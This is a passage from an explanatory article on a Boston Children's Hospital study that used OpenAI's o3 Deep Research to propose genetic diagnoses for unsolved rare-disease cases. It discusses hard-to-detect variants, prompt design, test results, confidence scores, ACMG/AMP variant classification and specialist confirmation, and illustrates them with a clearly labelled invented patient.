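The first is structural variants, which include large deletions and duplications, as well as stretches of DNA that are reversed or attached to the wrong chromosome. They are easy to miss in a list of small differences, because a missing stretch often shows up only as a drop in the number of reads. In the invented case, suppose the copy of Gene C that the girl inherited from her mother lacks an entire exon. Neither copy would then work, and Gene C could be the cause of her illness, but the table might look exactly the same. The brain malformation study found a real deletion that removed a single exon of *PAFAH1B1*, and another that removed parts of three neighbouring genes.

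Repeat expansions are a different problem because of their length. In fragile X syndrome, a common inherited cause of intellectual disability, a sequence of three bases repeats more than 200 times in a row, making a stretch of over 600 bases. The usual sequencing machines read about 150 bases at a time, so no single read can span the stretch and show its length.

Deep-intronic changes lie far inside introns, the non-coding stretches between a gene's exons. When a cell uses a gene, it makes a working copy, then splices it by cutting out the introns and joining the exons. A change deep in an intron can create a false cutting point, so that a piece of the intron stays in and disrupts the protein. Such changes are hard to recognize, partly because researchers still don't know all the normal cutting points. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told The New York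 Times that scientists had been trying to list them for 25 years and were "still not really there".

The last is mosaicism. A mosaic variant may appear in 10% of the reads instead of half, and software can easily misclassify it as an error. If no cells in the blood or saliva sample carry the variant, it won't appear at all.

The model could still find one of these changes by chance, as it did with chromosome 22. But finding nothing in a patient's file was only weak evidence against a genetic cause.

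### Privacy

The team removed identifying details from the files before giving them to the model. US health privacy law allows a hospital to do this either by removing 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers and exact dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of anyone recognizing the patient is very small. OpenAI does not specify which method the team used.

Protected health information is the legal term for health information that can be tied to a particular person. OpenAI says the researchers did not use or send any of it outside "approved environments", but does not explain that phrase. Boston Children's has its own secure version of ChatGPT, which Brownstein said is behind the hospital's firewall. Research teams use it, according to OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026). The study may have run there, but neither source links the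 two.

Brownstein told ABC News that privacy protections are central to using this kind of technology (Anthony, 2026, *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*). Privacy is harder to guarantee for patients with rare diseases. When only a few dozen people in the world have a condition, one of them may be identifiable from an age, a list of symptoms and a variant, even without a name. The model also searched the web as it worked. A search for a gene and a symptom reveals very little, but one that combined an exact variant with a full list of features could reveal more. In its account, OpenAI does not explain what limits the team placed on searches.

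The hospital must also have kept a way to match each file to its patient, because clinicians later had to contact the families.

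## How o3 Deep Research proposed candidate diagnoses

OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025 as a ChatGPT feature for questions that would take a person hours of reading. The user submits a request and receives a report with citations 5 to 30 minutes later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The feature ran on a version of o3, a then-unreleased reasoning model, that OpenAI had adapted for browsing the web and analyzing data.

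### How the tool works

OpenAI trained the model through reinforcement learning. The model attempted many research tasks, another model graded the attempts, and training made the model more likely to repeat approaches that earned good grades. Some tasks had a known answer, and for open-ended ones the grader used a list of criteria, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). This taught the model to search, click through pages, interpret files and write short Python programs for calculations.

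The model makes a plan and works through it step by step. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, it can search the web, open a page and find text within a page. It can follow up a promising lead or abandon a poor one based on what it reads. OpenAI published the steps from one test question, which asked for a compound studied in a 2012 journal article that did not mention plasmons, a phenomenon in physics. The model's early searches kept turning up articles about plasmons. It ruled these out, looked for a cached copy of a page it had trouble opening, and changed its search terms to find articles on other topics.

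At the end, the model writes a report that cites specific passages from its sources. Developers also get a log of the searches it ran and the pages it opened.

The model's training data ended on June 1, 2024, according to OpenAI's *o3-deep-research*. If researchers linked a gene to a disease after that date, the model could use the link only by retrieving the paper during a run. This made web search essential for reanalysis, which depends heavily on recent discoveries.

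The model could also take in only 200,000 tokens of text at once (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). At 20 tokens per row, a table of 10,000 variants would fill that limit and leave no room for web pages. A row with a gene's name, the exact change, its rarity and the read counts for three people would probably need more than 20. The model may have read the largest tables in parts or searched them with Python, but OpenAI's account of the study does not explain how it handled them.

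Newer models have since replaced o3 Deep Research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that ChatGPT's version of the tool moved to GPT-5.2. Developers lost access to o3-deep-research on July 23, 2026, five weeks after the study appeared, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The ordinary o3 model is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement. Without special access to the old model, another hospital cannot repeat the study exactly. A newer model might do better, but it would need its own tests on solved cases.

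### The prompt

OpenAI describes the prompt without reproducing it. The team asked for the most plausible molecular explanation of the patient's illness, preferably a single gene, and told the model to show its work.

Beggs and Brownstein supplied much of the prompt's content. Shringarpure told OpenAI's July 2026 panel that he began by asking them what problem the model should solve, what output they wanted, which pitfalls it should avoid and what good practice looks like in this kind of analysis. The team then ran the prompt on cases with known answers, looked for patterns in the mistakes and added warnings about them. For example, Shringarpure said the model should treat a variant as real only if enough reads cover it. He said human analysts make similar mistakes with such complex data.

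The prompt had to be thorough because the model might be unable to ask questions. In ChatGPT, a separate model asks the user to clarify the request before research begins. According to OpenAI, the developer version skips this step and works with whatever it receives. The company does not specify which version the team used. With either version, the model could not examine the patient or ask a parent whether the child had ever produced tears.

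*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, a Vanderbilt study, gives an example of such instructions. The researchers gave GPT-4o and a small open model clinical summaries of 90 patients from the network, with instructions to "generate a list of the most plausible and specific disease diagnoses", starting with genetic ones. The Boston team wanted an argument for a particular variant as well as the name of a disease.

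### Working through the invented case

The team wanted the model to connect a patient's symptoms, the pattern of inheritance, the evidence on each variant and the scientific literature. The steps below describe that task in a logical order, but nobody observed how the model reached its answers. It may have settled on a gene early and found the arguments afterward. Even the commentary that ChatGPT users see during a search is a second model's summary of the reasoning, according to OpenAI.

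The invented seven-year-old has foot drop, weak lower legs, high-arched feet and hearing loss, and the model has to match these features to genes. The first three often occur together in inherited nerve diseases, but many genes can cause them. Hearing loss is less common in these diseases, so it narrows the search. Perhaps 30 of the genes in her table have some known connection to nerve disease, and only a few of those also affect hearing.

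The next step is to consider **inheritance**. Gene A fits a recessive disease because the girl inherited a different variant from each parent. Gene B appears to have a de novo variant.

The model then has to weigh the evidence on each variant, including signal quality. The prompt's warning about low depth applies to Gene B. Without it, a model might rank Gene B first because its variant is so rare and damaging.

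**The literature search** can fill in what the table leaves out. Suppose the model searches for Gene A together with nerve disease and hearing loss, and finds a 2025 paper, too recent for it to have learned about in training. The paper describes 12 patients, five of whom lost their hearing as children, and a laboratory experiment in which the girl's missense variant cut the protein's activity to a tenth of normal. A person might have found the same paper, but the model can keep reading long after a person would stop. Brownstein said that in one real case it got to page 30 of the search results.

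Finally, the model has to write a justification and give a confidence score. Its report on the girl might contain the following, again with invented numbers.

| Candidate | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A, both variants | One from each parent; the 2025 paper describes similar patients | No laboratory has classified the missense variant | 82 |
| Gene B, nonsense | Very rare and damaging; neither parent appears to have it | Too few reads in the girl and her father | 25 |
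| Gene C, missense | Pathogenic in ClinVar; strong signal | The disease is recessive and she has one damaged copy | 10 |

The scores are the model's own estimates, and a score of 82 does not mean an 82% chance of being right. A geneticist would first check that the 2025 paper covers the same variant. For Gene B, a laboratory could sequence the site again in the girl and her father.

### What the team got back

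The model usually proposed between two and half a dozen possible causes per case, Beggs told OpenAI's panel, and sometimes none of them was right. Although it was prompted for a single-gene cause, it occasionally proposed that two genes were jointly responsible. It could apparently also answer without naming a cause, since OpenAI mentions "unknown" answers from its tests on solved cases.

The researchers told ABC News that the model took about six to 10 minutes per case, as Anthony reports. At that speed, running all 376 cases once, one after another, would take about 38 to 63 hours, not including the time needed to prepare the files or check the answers. If each case produced two to six candidate diagnoses, the specialists would have had roughly 750 to 2,250 to consider. The study did not measure how much time the model saved overall.

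Checking a proposed variant is easier than searching for one. In *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026), Brownstein said that geneticists no longer had to find the variant in the sequence themselves and could instead start with the model's argument and look for a flaw.

A gene-ranking program such as Exomiser returns a score for each gene rather than a written argument. For the girl, it might rank Gene A first with a score of 0.91 and Gene B second with 0.84. The program cannot cite a paper that doesn't exist, and it gives the same result each time for the same input, while o3's answer can change between runs.

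Ranking programs may still rank diagnoses better than language models do. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared seven language models with the ranking program Exomiser on 5,213 cases, by how high each ranked the correct diagnosis, and none of the models matched Exomiser. That study tested how well the models could name a disease, whereas the Boston team also gave its model a table of variants and let it search the web. The study's result is still a good reason not to assume that a language model would beat existing software on the same patients.

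### How a convincing explanation can be wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. Training and web search make true statements more likely, but a false sentence about a gene can be just as fluent as a true one. When OpenAI launched deep research, it warned that the tool sometimes invented facts or drew wrong conclusions, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumors, and often failed to convey how uncertain its answers were.

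A real source can also mislead. Suppose the 2025 paper had tested a different missense variant in Gene A, one that changes the neighboring amino acid. The model could cite the paper, describe the experiment accurately and still be wrong about the girl, whose own variant might be harmless. To catch this mistake, someone would have to compare the exact variant in the paper with the one in her file, not just check that the paper exists.

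A model can reach the wrong conclusion even when every statement in its argument is true. For example, the girl might also have a rare variant in Gene D, which is active in nerve cells. Her legs and hearing both depend on nerves, so damage to Gene D could explain all her symptoms. But thousands of genes are active in nerve cells, and a model with variants in hundreds of genes to choose from can nearly always construct a similar explanation for one of them. Other patients with the same illness and damage to the same gene are much stronger evidence.

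Missing evidence is harder to spot because there is no citation to check. In his blog post *Deep research System Card*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that a reader can catch most invented facts by following the references but cannot easily tell what the searches failed to find. For example, if the model missed a paper reporting the girl's missense variant in 20 healthy adults, its case for Gene A would look stronger than it should.

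The model may also have been too likely to give an answer when it lacked enough information. OpenAI tested it for social bias using some questions that had a clear answer and others that gave too little information, for which the correct choice was "unknown". It got 95% of the first kind right but only 63% of the second. The test did not involve genetics, but the same tendency would be a problem in this study if filtering had removed the true cause from a patient's table, because the best answer would then be that nothing in the table explains the illness.

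A wrong candidate might also be harder to dismiss when it comes with a detailed explanation than when it comes with a low score. Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country told Spichak that an AI's errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, where evidence is poor and uncertainty is high. Viñas's research suggests that doctors can keep trusting an AI's judgment even after new clinical information shows it is wrong.

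### Reasoning or curated data?

Shringarpure could not tell the July panel's audience how much each contributed to the result. He said the team had used the best model available at the time, but he did not remember whether it had tried any others. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with another model, gene-ranking software or less carefully prepared files.

Research on a different system suggests that filtering matters a great deal. *aiDIVA* reports that putting all of a patient's coding variants into a prompt often makes a language model's answers worse, because the irrelevant ones interfere. Its developers therefore used conventional machine learning and scoring formulas to choose plausible variants, and gave the language model only those. In solved cases collected after they had trained the system, the combination ranked the true cause among its top three candidates 93.3% of the time.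 The figure was 83.9% for a version that used no information from ClinVar or a similar database. The Boston model still had to sort through thousands of variants per patient.

Some of the 18 diagnoses may have needed little reasoning. OpenAI says that in several cases public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A simple program that compared every patient's table with the latest version of ClinVar might have flagged those variants. Someone would still have had to check that the disease fitted the patient.

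To answer the question properly, the team would have to vary the model and the data separately on the same cases. It could give o3 Deep Research and Exomiser both the filtered table and the full list of variants. Here are invented results for 100 solved cases:

| Correct answers out of 100 | Filtered table | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 70 | 62 |
| o3 Deep Research | 86 | 45 |

With these numbers, the language model would solve 16 more cases than Exomiser from the same filtered table, and that gain would be due to the model itself. But it would solve 41 fewer cases without the filtering, so the curated data would be essential. If Exomiser had instead solved 85 cases from the filtered table, the choice of model would hardly matter.

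A third test could run the same model without web search to show how much the results depended on finding recent papers. The full list would be a hard test for o3 Deep Research. Its 500,000 rows outnumber the tokens the model can hold, so the model would have to write code to filter the list itself.

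## Tests on patients whose diagnosis was already known

The team first tested the model on patients for whom specialists already had a genetic diagnosis. This let the team compare the model's answer with the known one almost at once and, if the two differed, work out why. Checking a proposed cause in an unsolved case can take hours of reading and a new laboratory test.

In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, before the team used o3, Brownstein said she was not using web search because there was so much garbage on the web, and that she still couldn't get ChatGPT's citations to work properly. At first she had wondered whether a tool would save any time if she had to check everything it produced. She hoped to be solving cases with AI within a year but didn't know whether that would happen.

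### Revising the prompt

Spichak reports that the model seemed to do poorly at first. Shringarpure told OpenAI's panel that the share of correct answers rose to roughly 80% to 90% as he, Beggs and Brownstein kept adding warnings about recurring mistakes. At that point he thought the output was worth a human analyst's time.

Brownstein had run into a different problem with earlier models. When she asked whether a gene was related to a symptom, the model sometimes answered yes by combining several studies, but she wanted one paper that showed the connection directly. For example, one paper might show that a gene controls a protein, and another that people with hearing loss have too little of that protein, but neither would describe a deaf patient with a damaged copy of the gene. She looked for ways to ask simpler questions, though she acknowledged that some of the longer chains of reasoning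 might be right.

One trial convinced Brownstein that the model was ready. The team gave it 20 solved cases, and its answer matched the known diagnosis in 19. When the specialists re-examined the last case, they found that the patient had two genetic problems. They had identified only one, while the model's answer included both. "We were wrong," Brownstein said. She explained that when a patient's symptoms don't quite fit a diagnosis, doctors may assume that the disease causes a wider range of symptoms than the textbooks describe, and overlook a second disease.

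The specialists rechecked that case because the model disagreed with them. Brownstein did not mention a similar check of the other 19 cases, where the model and the specialists could both have missed something. Twenty cases is also a small test. A model that was right 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of getting at least 19 of the 20 right.

### The three larger test sets

OpenAI reports results for three more sets of solved cases, without explaining whether any of the 20 earlier cases were among them.

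| Test set | What counted as correct | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 cases of various rare conditions | The right gene and variant, in both of two runs | 48 | 94% |
| 57 neuromuscular cases | The right diagnosis, in both of two runs | 45 | 79% |
| 15 long-read genomes | The right gene | 15 | 100% |
| The same 15 genomes | Both disease-causing alleles | 12 | 80% |

For the first two sets, the team ran the model twice on each case and counted a success only if both answers were right. The 94% and 79% therefore come from a stricter test than a single run, because the model can give different answers to the same question. For example, if it picked the right gene for a certain patient half the time, it would be right twice in a row only a quarter of the time.

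The model fell short in 15 cases across these two sets. OpenAI does not say in how many of them one of the two runs was right. If there were many, running the model a few more times and comparing the answers might have produced the right diagnosis in some of them. But more runs would only have made a wrong answer look more reliable in cases where the model made the same mistake twice.

OpenAI also doesn't explain why the neuromuscular result was lower. One likely reason is that damage to many different genes causes much the same weakness, so a patient's symptoms narrow the search less.

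**Long-read sequencing** reads DNA in stretches of thousands or tens of thousands of bases, long enough to span many of the repeats that the usual short-read machines can't resolve. It can also show whether two variants lie on the same copy of a gene, because one read may cover both. With short reads, analysts usually need the parents' DNA to determine this.

A full explanation of a recessive disease has to account for the damage to both copies, or alleles, of a gene. This is easy if both copies have the same variant. If the variants differ, one may be obvious and lead the model to the right gene, while the other is hard to recognize.

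*Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes* describes a patient with two *GEMIN5* variants. One changes a single amino acid, and the other lies two bases outside an exon, where it is likely to disrupt splicing. Nobody had reported either variant before. A model that found only the splicing variant could still name the right gene, but the diagnosis would be incomplete. In other patients the second variant is a large deletion, which the variant table may not show.

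Fifteen genomes are too few to show that the model nearly always finds the right gene. A model with a true success rate of 82% would get all 15 right about one time in 20. OpenAI does not mention duplicate runs for this set, so this test may also have been easier than the other two.

### Why the results may be too optimistic

OpenAI says that these evaluations "aided in prompt development", so at least some of the results seem to come from cases that the team used to improve the prompt. This tends to inflate a score, by an amount that depends on the changes. A warning about low read depth should help with any patient, but an instruction that the team added to fix one difficult case might raise the score by one without helping to diagnose other patients.

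The usual safeguard is to set some patients aside, finish the prompt, and then test it on them once. Under the *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies*, researchers should report whether the patients they used for prompt engineering were independent of those in the final test. OpenAI does not mention a separate group. A prompt that is mostly general advice probably can't be fitted very closely to all 123 cases in the three sets, so such fitting alone is unlikely to account for most of the model's success.

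A more serious possibility is that o3 found some of the diagnoses already published. Researchers often publish solved cases with the patient's symptoms, age and exact variant. Wong (2026) notes that deep research agents search the internet in real time, so o3 could have found such a paper online, as well as through its training data. If the paper described the patient in the case file, o3 would get the right answer without having to work out the cause.

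The file could also have contained clues that existed only because someone had already solved the case. A laboratory that makes a diagnosis may submit the variant to ClinVar as pathogenic, and the variant table included ClinVar classifications. Doctors who know what a patient has may also look for the typical features of that disease and record the ones they find, which makes the list of symptoms match the disease more closely.

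Reanalysis requires finding papers about other patients. To distinguish this from finding the patient's own diagnosis, the team could have used unpublished solved cases, removed ClinVar entries based on the same patient, and given the model only the symptoms that doctors had recorded before the diagnosis. OpenAI does not describe any of these precautions or say how many of the solved cases were already public.

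Even a test without such leaks would involve easier patients, because specialists had already solved every case with existing methods. The Manton Center's diagnosis rate has depended heavily on which patients it sees. Brownstein told The Cognitive Revolution that when she started in 2011, an exome cost close to $4,000 and the hospital sequenced only patients who seemed very likely to have a genetic disease. About 80% got a diagnosis. By the time of the interview, an exome cost $160 and most families had already had a negative sequencing test. The rate was closer to 10%, even though the center's methods had improved, because the cases were much harder.

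Each solved case had a known genetic cause, so these cases also could not show how the model behaves when no cause can be identified from the file, which may be true of many of the 376 unsolved cases. The team could have tested this by deleting the causal variant from some of the solved patients' tables, so that any confident candidate would be a false alarm. OpenAI does not report such a test.

### What the confidence scores meant

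The model gave a confidence score with its answers, and on solved cases the scores were usually higher when it was right. OpenAI reports a "mean minimum score" of 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for incorrect or unknown ones. It does not define the term, but the team probably took the lower score from each pair of runs and averaged them. For example, if the model scored the right gene 91 in one run and 84 in the other, the case would count as 84.

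The gap between the averages is large, but it doesn't show how often wrong answers got high scores. Ten wrong answers could average 42 because they all scored about 42, which would make them easy to spot. But if five scored 4 and five scored 80, the average would also be 42, and a reviewer might easily mistake the five high-scoring answers for correct ones. The lower average is also probably based on few cases, since the model rarely failed.

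OpenAI says the model's scores were "not calibrated probabilities". Nobody had adjusted them to match how often the answers were right, so answers with a score of 80 were not necessarily correct about 80% of the time. Even if someone had adjusted the scores using solved cases, they could still have been badly wrong for unsolved ones.

To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the model's right answers score at least 80, but only 10% of its wrong answers do. Suppose also that it is right in 80 of 100 solved cases but only 10 of 100 unsolved ones.

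| | 100 solved cases | 100 unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 10 |
| Right answers that score at least 80 | 64 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that score at least 80 | 2 | 9 |
| Share of high-scoring answers that are right | 97% | 47% |

The model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns. But wrong answers are so much more common among the unsolved cases that fewer than half of the high-scoring answers there are right. A specialist who had learned from the solved cases to trust high scores would accept too many false candidates.

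The scores could still help the team decide what to read first. In the unsolved column of the invented example, a reviewer who started with the 17 high-scoring answers would find eight of the ten correct ones, while 17 picked at random would be expected to include fewer than two. The other two correct answers would be among the 83 with lower scores, and a reviewer who ran out of time might never reach them. OpenAI says the scores helped the reviewers focus on the most promising candidates, but that the team did not use them as a substitute for evidence.

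## How specialists reviewed and confirmed a candidate

At least two members of the research team reviewed each candidate. They judged the variant by the ACMG/AMP criteria, the rules that clinical laboratories use, and settled any disagreement by consensus. For a finding to count as a diagnosis, OpenAI says, four things had to happen:

- qualified experts reviewed the evidence
- they classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic
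- a CLIA-certified laboratory confirmed the variant
- the clinical team returned the result to the family

The last condition makes the count conservative, because it excludes cases in which a laboratory had confirmed a variant but nobody had yet told the family.

OpenAI does not name the reviewers. It also doesn't say how often they disagreed or whether each reached a verdict before hearing the other's. Two people who decide separately are more likely to catch a mistake than two who read the same report and discuss it.

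### The rules for judging a variant

Two professional bodies issued the criteria in 2015: ACMG, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, and AMP, the Association for Molecular Pathology. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz et al., 2015) lists 16 kinds of evidence that a variant causes disease and 12 kinds that it does not, and gives each a strength. Many laboratories now express these strengths as points, a method introduced in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020).

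| Strength | Points | Evidence that a variant causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 8 | It should stop the gene from working, and loss of that gene is a known cause of the disease |
| Strong | 4 | It is de novo, and tests confirm who both parents are; a reliable laboratory experiment shows damage; it is much more common in patients than in other people; it makes the same amino acid change as a known pathogenic variant |
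| Moderate | 2 | It is absent from population databases, or extremely rare if the disease is recessive; a patient with a recessive disease has a pathogenic variant on the other copy; a different change to the same amino acid is pathogenic; it lies in a critical part of the protein; it changes the protein's length; it seems to be de novo, but nobody has confirmed the parents' identity |
| Supporting | 1 | Prediction programs agree that it is harmful; several sick relatives share it; it is a missense variant in a gene that rarely tolerates them; the patient's features point to one gene; a reputable laboratory calls it pathogenic but has not shared its evidence |

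Reviewers can raise or lower the strength of a piece of evidence if they have a reason. For example, finding the variant on the other copy of the gene from a pathogenic one can be worth four points instead of two if it occurs in several patients. Prediction programs together count for only one point, however many agree, because they rely on much the same data. Richards and colleagues report that most programs are 65% to 80% accurate on known missense variants.

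Evidence against a variant subtracts points from its score. A variant loses four points if it is too common to explain the disease, if a healthy adult has it when the disease should have appeared in childhood, if a reliable experiment shows no damage, or if sick relatives lack it. Weaker evidence, such as a clear alternative cause for the patient's illness, subtracts one point. If more than 5% of the copies of a gene in the population carry the variant, laboratories can call it benign on that basis alone.

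A variant is classified as pathogenic at a total of 10 or more, likely pathogenic at 6 to 9, of uncertain significance at 0 to 5, and likely benign or benign below 0. Teaching slides from the Mayo Clinic (2026) and a talk by Laner (2026) both give these ranges. Their cutoffs between "likely benign" and "benign" differ (−6 in the slides, −4 in the talk), but this doesn't affect a diagnosis.

Each point multiplies the odds that a variant causes disease by about 2.08, so two points multiply them by 4.33, four by 18.7 and eight by 350. The calculation starts from a 10% chance that the variant causes disease, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone looks at the evidence. Six points multiply those odds by about 81, which raises them to 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. Ten points raise the chance to just over 99%. Five points raise it to about 81%, which is too low for a diagnosis.

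The 2015 working group considered a points system, and most of the specialists it consulted liked the idea. The group decided against it because exact numbers would suggest more precise knowledge than anyone had. That is still a reason for caution, because the 10% starting chance is reasonable for a variant in a gene that doctors already suspect but may be far too high for one that turns up unexpectedly in a search of the whole genome. Richards and colleagues advise asking for more evidence when a variant is unrelated to the reason for the test.

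### A newer edition, still in draft

The two organizations are preparing a new edition, version 4.0, with the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen, a US program that sets standards for interpreting genes and variants. It will keep the five classes and make points the official method for combining evidence, according to a conference notice from ACMG (2025). ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the start of the third round of trials, almost a month after the Boston study appeared. ClinGen warns that the draft's online calculator is not for clinical use. The Boston team would therefore have used the 2015 edition, though OpenAI does not say whether the reviewers counted points or used the original rules.

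Specialists can apply the draft's rules to the same evidence and still classify a variant differently. In an earlier trial of the draft, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave specialists at clinical laboratories the same evidence on 30 variants and asked them to classify each one (*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*). For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, uncertain or harmless. But for one large deletion, which removed part of a protein and left the rest readable, 16 classifications were likely pathogenic and 10 were uncertain. Laboratories probably disagree more often in ordinary work, because they also differ in which papers and patients they know about.

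### Two variants from the invented case

The model ranked Gene A first for the invented seven-year-old, with a confidence score of 82. She had inherited a frameshift in that gene from her mother and a missense variant from her father. Suppose that loss of Gene A is an established cause of recessive nerve disease, and that some of the 12 patients in the 2025 paper had the same frameshift on one copy of the gene and a known pathogenic variant on the other.

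The first reviewer accepts the model's statement that a laboratory experiment showed the missense variant to be harmful. This evidence adds four points, raising the variant's score to nine, which classifies it as likely pathogenic. The second reviewer finds in the paper that the experiment tested a different variant, which changes the neighboring amino acid. The reviewers discuss it and remove the four points.

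| Evidence | Frameshift | Missense |
|---|---|---|
| Should stop the gene from working | 8 | 0 |
| Rare enough for a recessive disease | 2 | 2 |
| Occurs opposite a pathogenic variant | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction programs agree it is harmful | 0 | 1 |
| Laboratory experiment | 0 | 0 |
| Symptoms fit the gene | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12: pathogenic** | **5: uncertain** |

In the third row, the frameshift's two points come from the patients in the paper, and the missense variant's two come from the girl herself, because her other copy of the gene has the frameshift. The reviewers could not use her missense variant to support the frameshift, because nobody has yet shown that the missense variant is harmful.

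The disease occurs only when both copies are damaged, so the girl does not have a diagnosis yet. She is one point short.

### Why matching symptoms count for so little

The girl's weak legs and hearing loss fit Gene A very well, but this fit adds no points. Richards and colleagues explain that almost everyone tested for a disease has symptoms of it. Imagine 100 children with the same symptoms as the girl. Damage to Gene A causes the symptoms in some of them. A few of the others will happen to have a rare, harmless variant in Gene A, and their symptoms will fit the gene just as well.

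A match can earn one point if the disease is distinctive and most people who have it test positive for a variant in the same gene. The gene must also have few harmless variants, and the family history must fit. Richards and colleagues give the example of Gorlin syndrome, which causes a recognizable combination of skin cancers, small pits in the palms and soles, and jaw cysts. Foot drop with hearing loss has too many possible causes to qualify.

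The rules are stricter still for a gene that nobody has linked to the patient's illness. Suppose Gene B is one of these, and the girl seems to have a de novo nonsense variant in it. Under the 2015 rules the variant has to stay uncertain, though a careless reviewer might give it eight points for stopping the gene and four for being de novo, and call it pathogenic. Everyone has about one de novo variant in their exome and around 100 in their whole genome, so finding one during a broad search is weak evidence. The reviewers would need other patients with a similar illness and damage to the same gene.

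Under the criteria, only the rarity data, experiments, and findings from relatives and other patients cited in an explanation of how a gene could cause the symptoms count as evidence, however persuasive the explanation is.

### Further tests

If a variant is uncertain, the team can look for more evidence. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the parents and other relatives, examining RNA to see whether cells splice the gene correctly, measuring an enzyme's activity, or asking other laboratories about similar patients. Often the team has to start with the family. In ClinVar, 78% of variants have an entry from only one laboratory, which suggests that most of these variants have been found in only one person.

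For the invented girl, a laboratory could measure how well the Gene A protein works in her cells. Her frameshift copy makes no working protein, so if the missense variant is harmless, her cells should have about half the normal activity, like her mother's. If the laboratory finds only 5%, the missense copy must be nearly useless too. If the test is well established, this result would add four points to the missense variant's score, raising it from five to nine, and both of her variants would then meet the standard.

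Such tests more often suggest that a variant is harmless. According to Mighton and colleagues, when laboratories reclassify an uncertain variant, they move it toward benign 75% to 95% of the time. Variants near the top of the uncertain range are more likely than others to be moved toward pathogenic, but a variant with five points can still turn out to be harmless.

Some cases needed no new experiments. Brownstein told OpenAI's July 2026 panel that some answers were a "no-brainer" because the variant was already known to be pathogenic and researchers had since linked its gene to the patient's illness. The suspected deletion on chromosome 22 needed another test, and follow-up genome sequencing confirmed it.

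### What a certified laboratory confirms

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 US law, set quality standards for laboratories whose results doctors use in patient care. Research laboratories usually lack CLIA certification. Some of the Manton Center's data were also many years old, so a mislabeled tube or sequencing error could have gone unnoticed for a decade.

Richards and colleagues recommend that laboratories check a variant with a second method before reporting it as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A laboratory can extract DNA from the sample again, sequence the site a second time, use a different kind of test or test the parents. Such a check would quickly settle whether the girl's Gene B variant, which appeared in only four of 11 reads, is real. OpenAI does not specify which methods the laboratories used for the 18 diagnoses.

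Confirming that a patient has a variant does not establish that it made them ill. For example, a certified laboratory could easily find the girl's pathogenic Gene C variant in her DNA, but as far as anyone can tell, she is only a carrier. Richards and colleagues separate the question of whether a variant can cause a disease from the question of whether it explains a particular patient's illness. Someone who knows both the gene and the patient has to answer the second question.

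A clinical laboratory contributes to that judgment with a report that classifies the variant, gives the evidence for the classification and offers an opinion on how much of the illness the variant explains. ACMG says a board-certified specialist should write it. The report is another check on the research team's conclusion, but the specialist relies largely on the same papers and databases, and OpenAI does not say whether the laboratories classified the variants from scratch.

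### Who did what

The model generated candidates and supporting arguments. Brownstein and Beggs, who helped design the process, are research geneticists with PhDs. They can judge whether a variant is likely to be harmful, but they are not physicians. OpenAI says physicians and other qualified clinical experts made every diagnosis.

Physicians can also examine the patient again with a particular disease in mind. Richards and colleagues describe a deaf patient with an uncertain variant in *SLC26A4*, the gene for Pendred syndrome. A CT scan might reveal an inner ear malformation that nobody had reason to look for earlier, which would strengthen the evidence that the variant caused the deafness.

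The clinical team then told the family. In at least one case, a genetic counselor from the Manton Center phoned the patient. Brownstein said she rarely meets families unless they ask to see her, and that those meetings are usually emotional.

Genetic counselors explain what a result means for the patient and for relatives. The invented girl's parents each carry one damaged copy of Gene A, so any further child would have a one-in-four chance of the disease. Her healthy older brother has a two-in-three chance of being a carrier. With a de novo variant, the risk to another child is usually low but not zero, because a parent may have the variant in some egg or sperm cells even if a blood test does not find it.

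A result can also reveal something nobody was looking for. Beggs recalled sequencing a sick child and finding a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The child had inherited the variant from the mother, a nurse, whose mother, sister and aunt had all had the disease. Until then, the family had not known the cancer was genetic.

### When the child has died

More than half of the 376 cases were children who had died suddenly. In these cases, the clinical team would return the result to the parents. A diagnosis may explain the death and can show whether siblings or future children are at risk. If the variant is in a gene that controls heart rhythm, for instance, doctors can test the siblings for it and monitor those who have it.

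These variants are harder to classify. Doctors can't examine the child again or measure an enzyme in fresh tissue, and any new test depends on what the hospital or medical examiner has stored. The child may also have seemed healthy until death, leaving few features to compare with known diseases. Even a de novo variant is weaker evidence when the illness could have many causes. Testing relatives can sometimes help. For example, if a father carries the variant and a heart tracing shows that he has the same rhythm disorder, the variant is more likely to be the cause.

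A mistake could put other children at risk. If the team blames a harmless variant for a child's death and a younger sister tests negative for it, her doctors might stop monitoring her heart even if she has inherited the real cause. A living patient's illness may eventually develop in a way that does not fit the diagnosis and make doctors doubt it, but after a death there may be no such warning.

### The reviewers saw the model's confidence

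OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewers knew the model's confidence scores when they judged whether its candidates were correct. They also used the scores to decide which candidates deserved the most attention.

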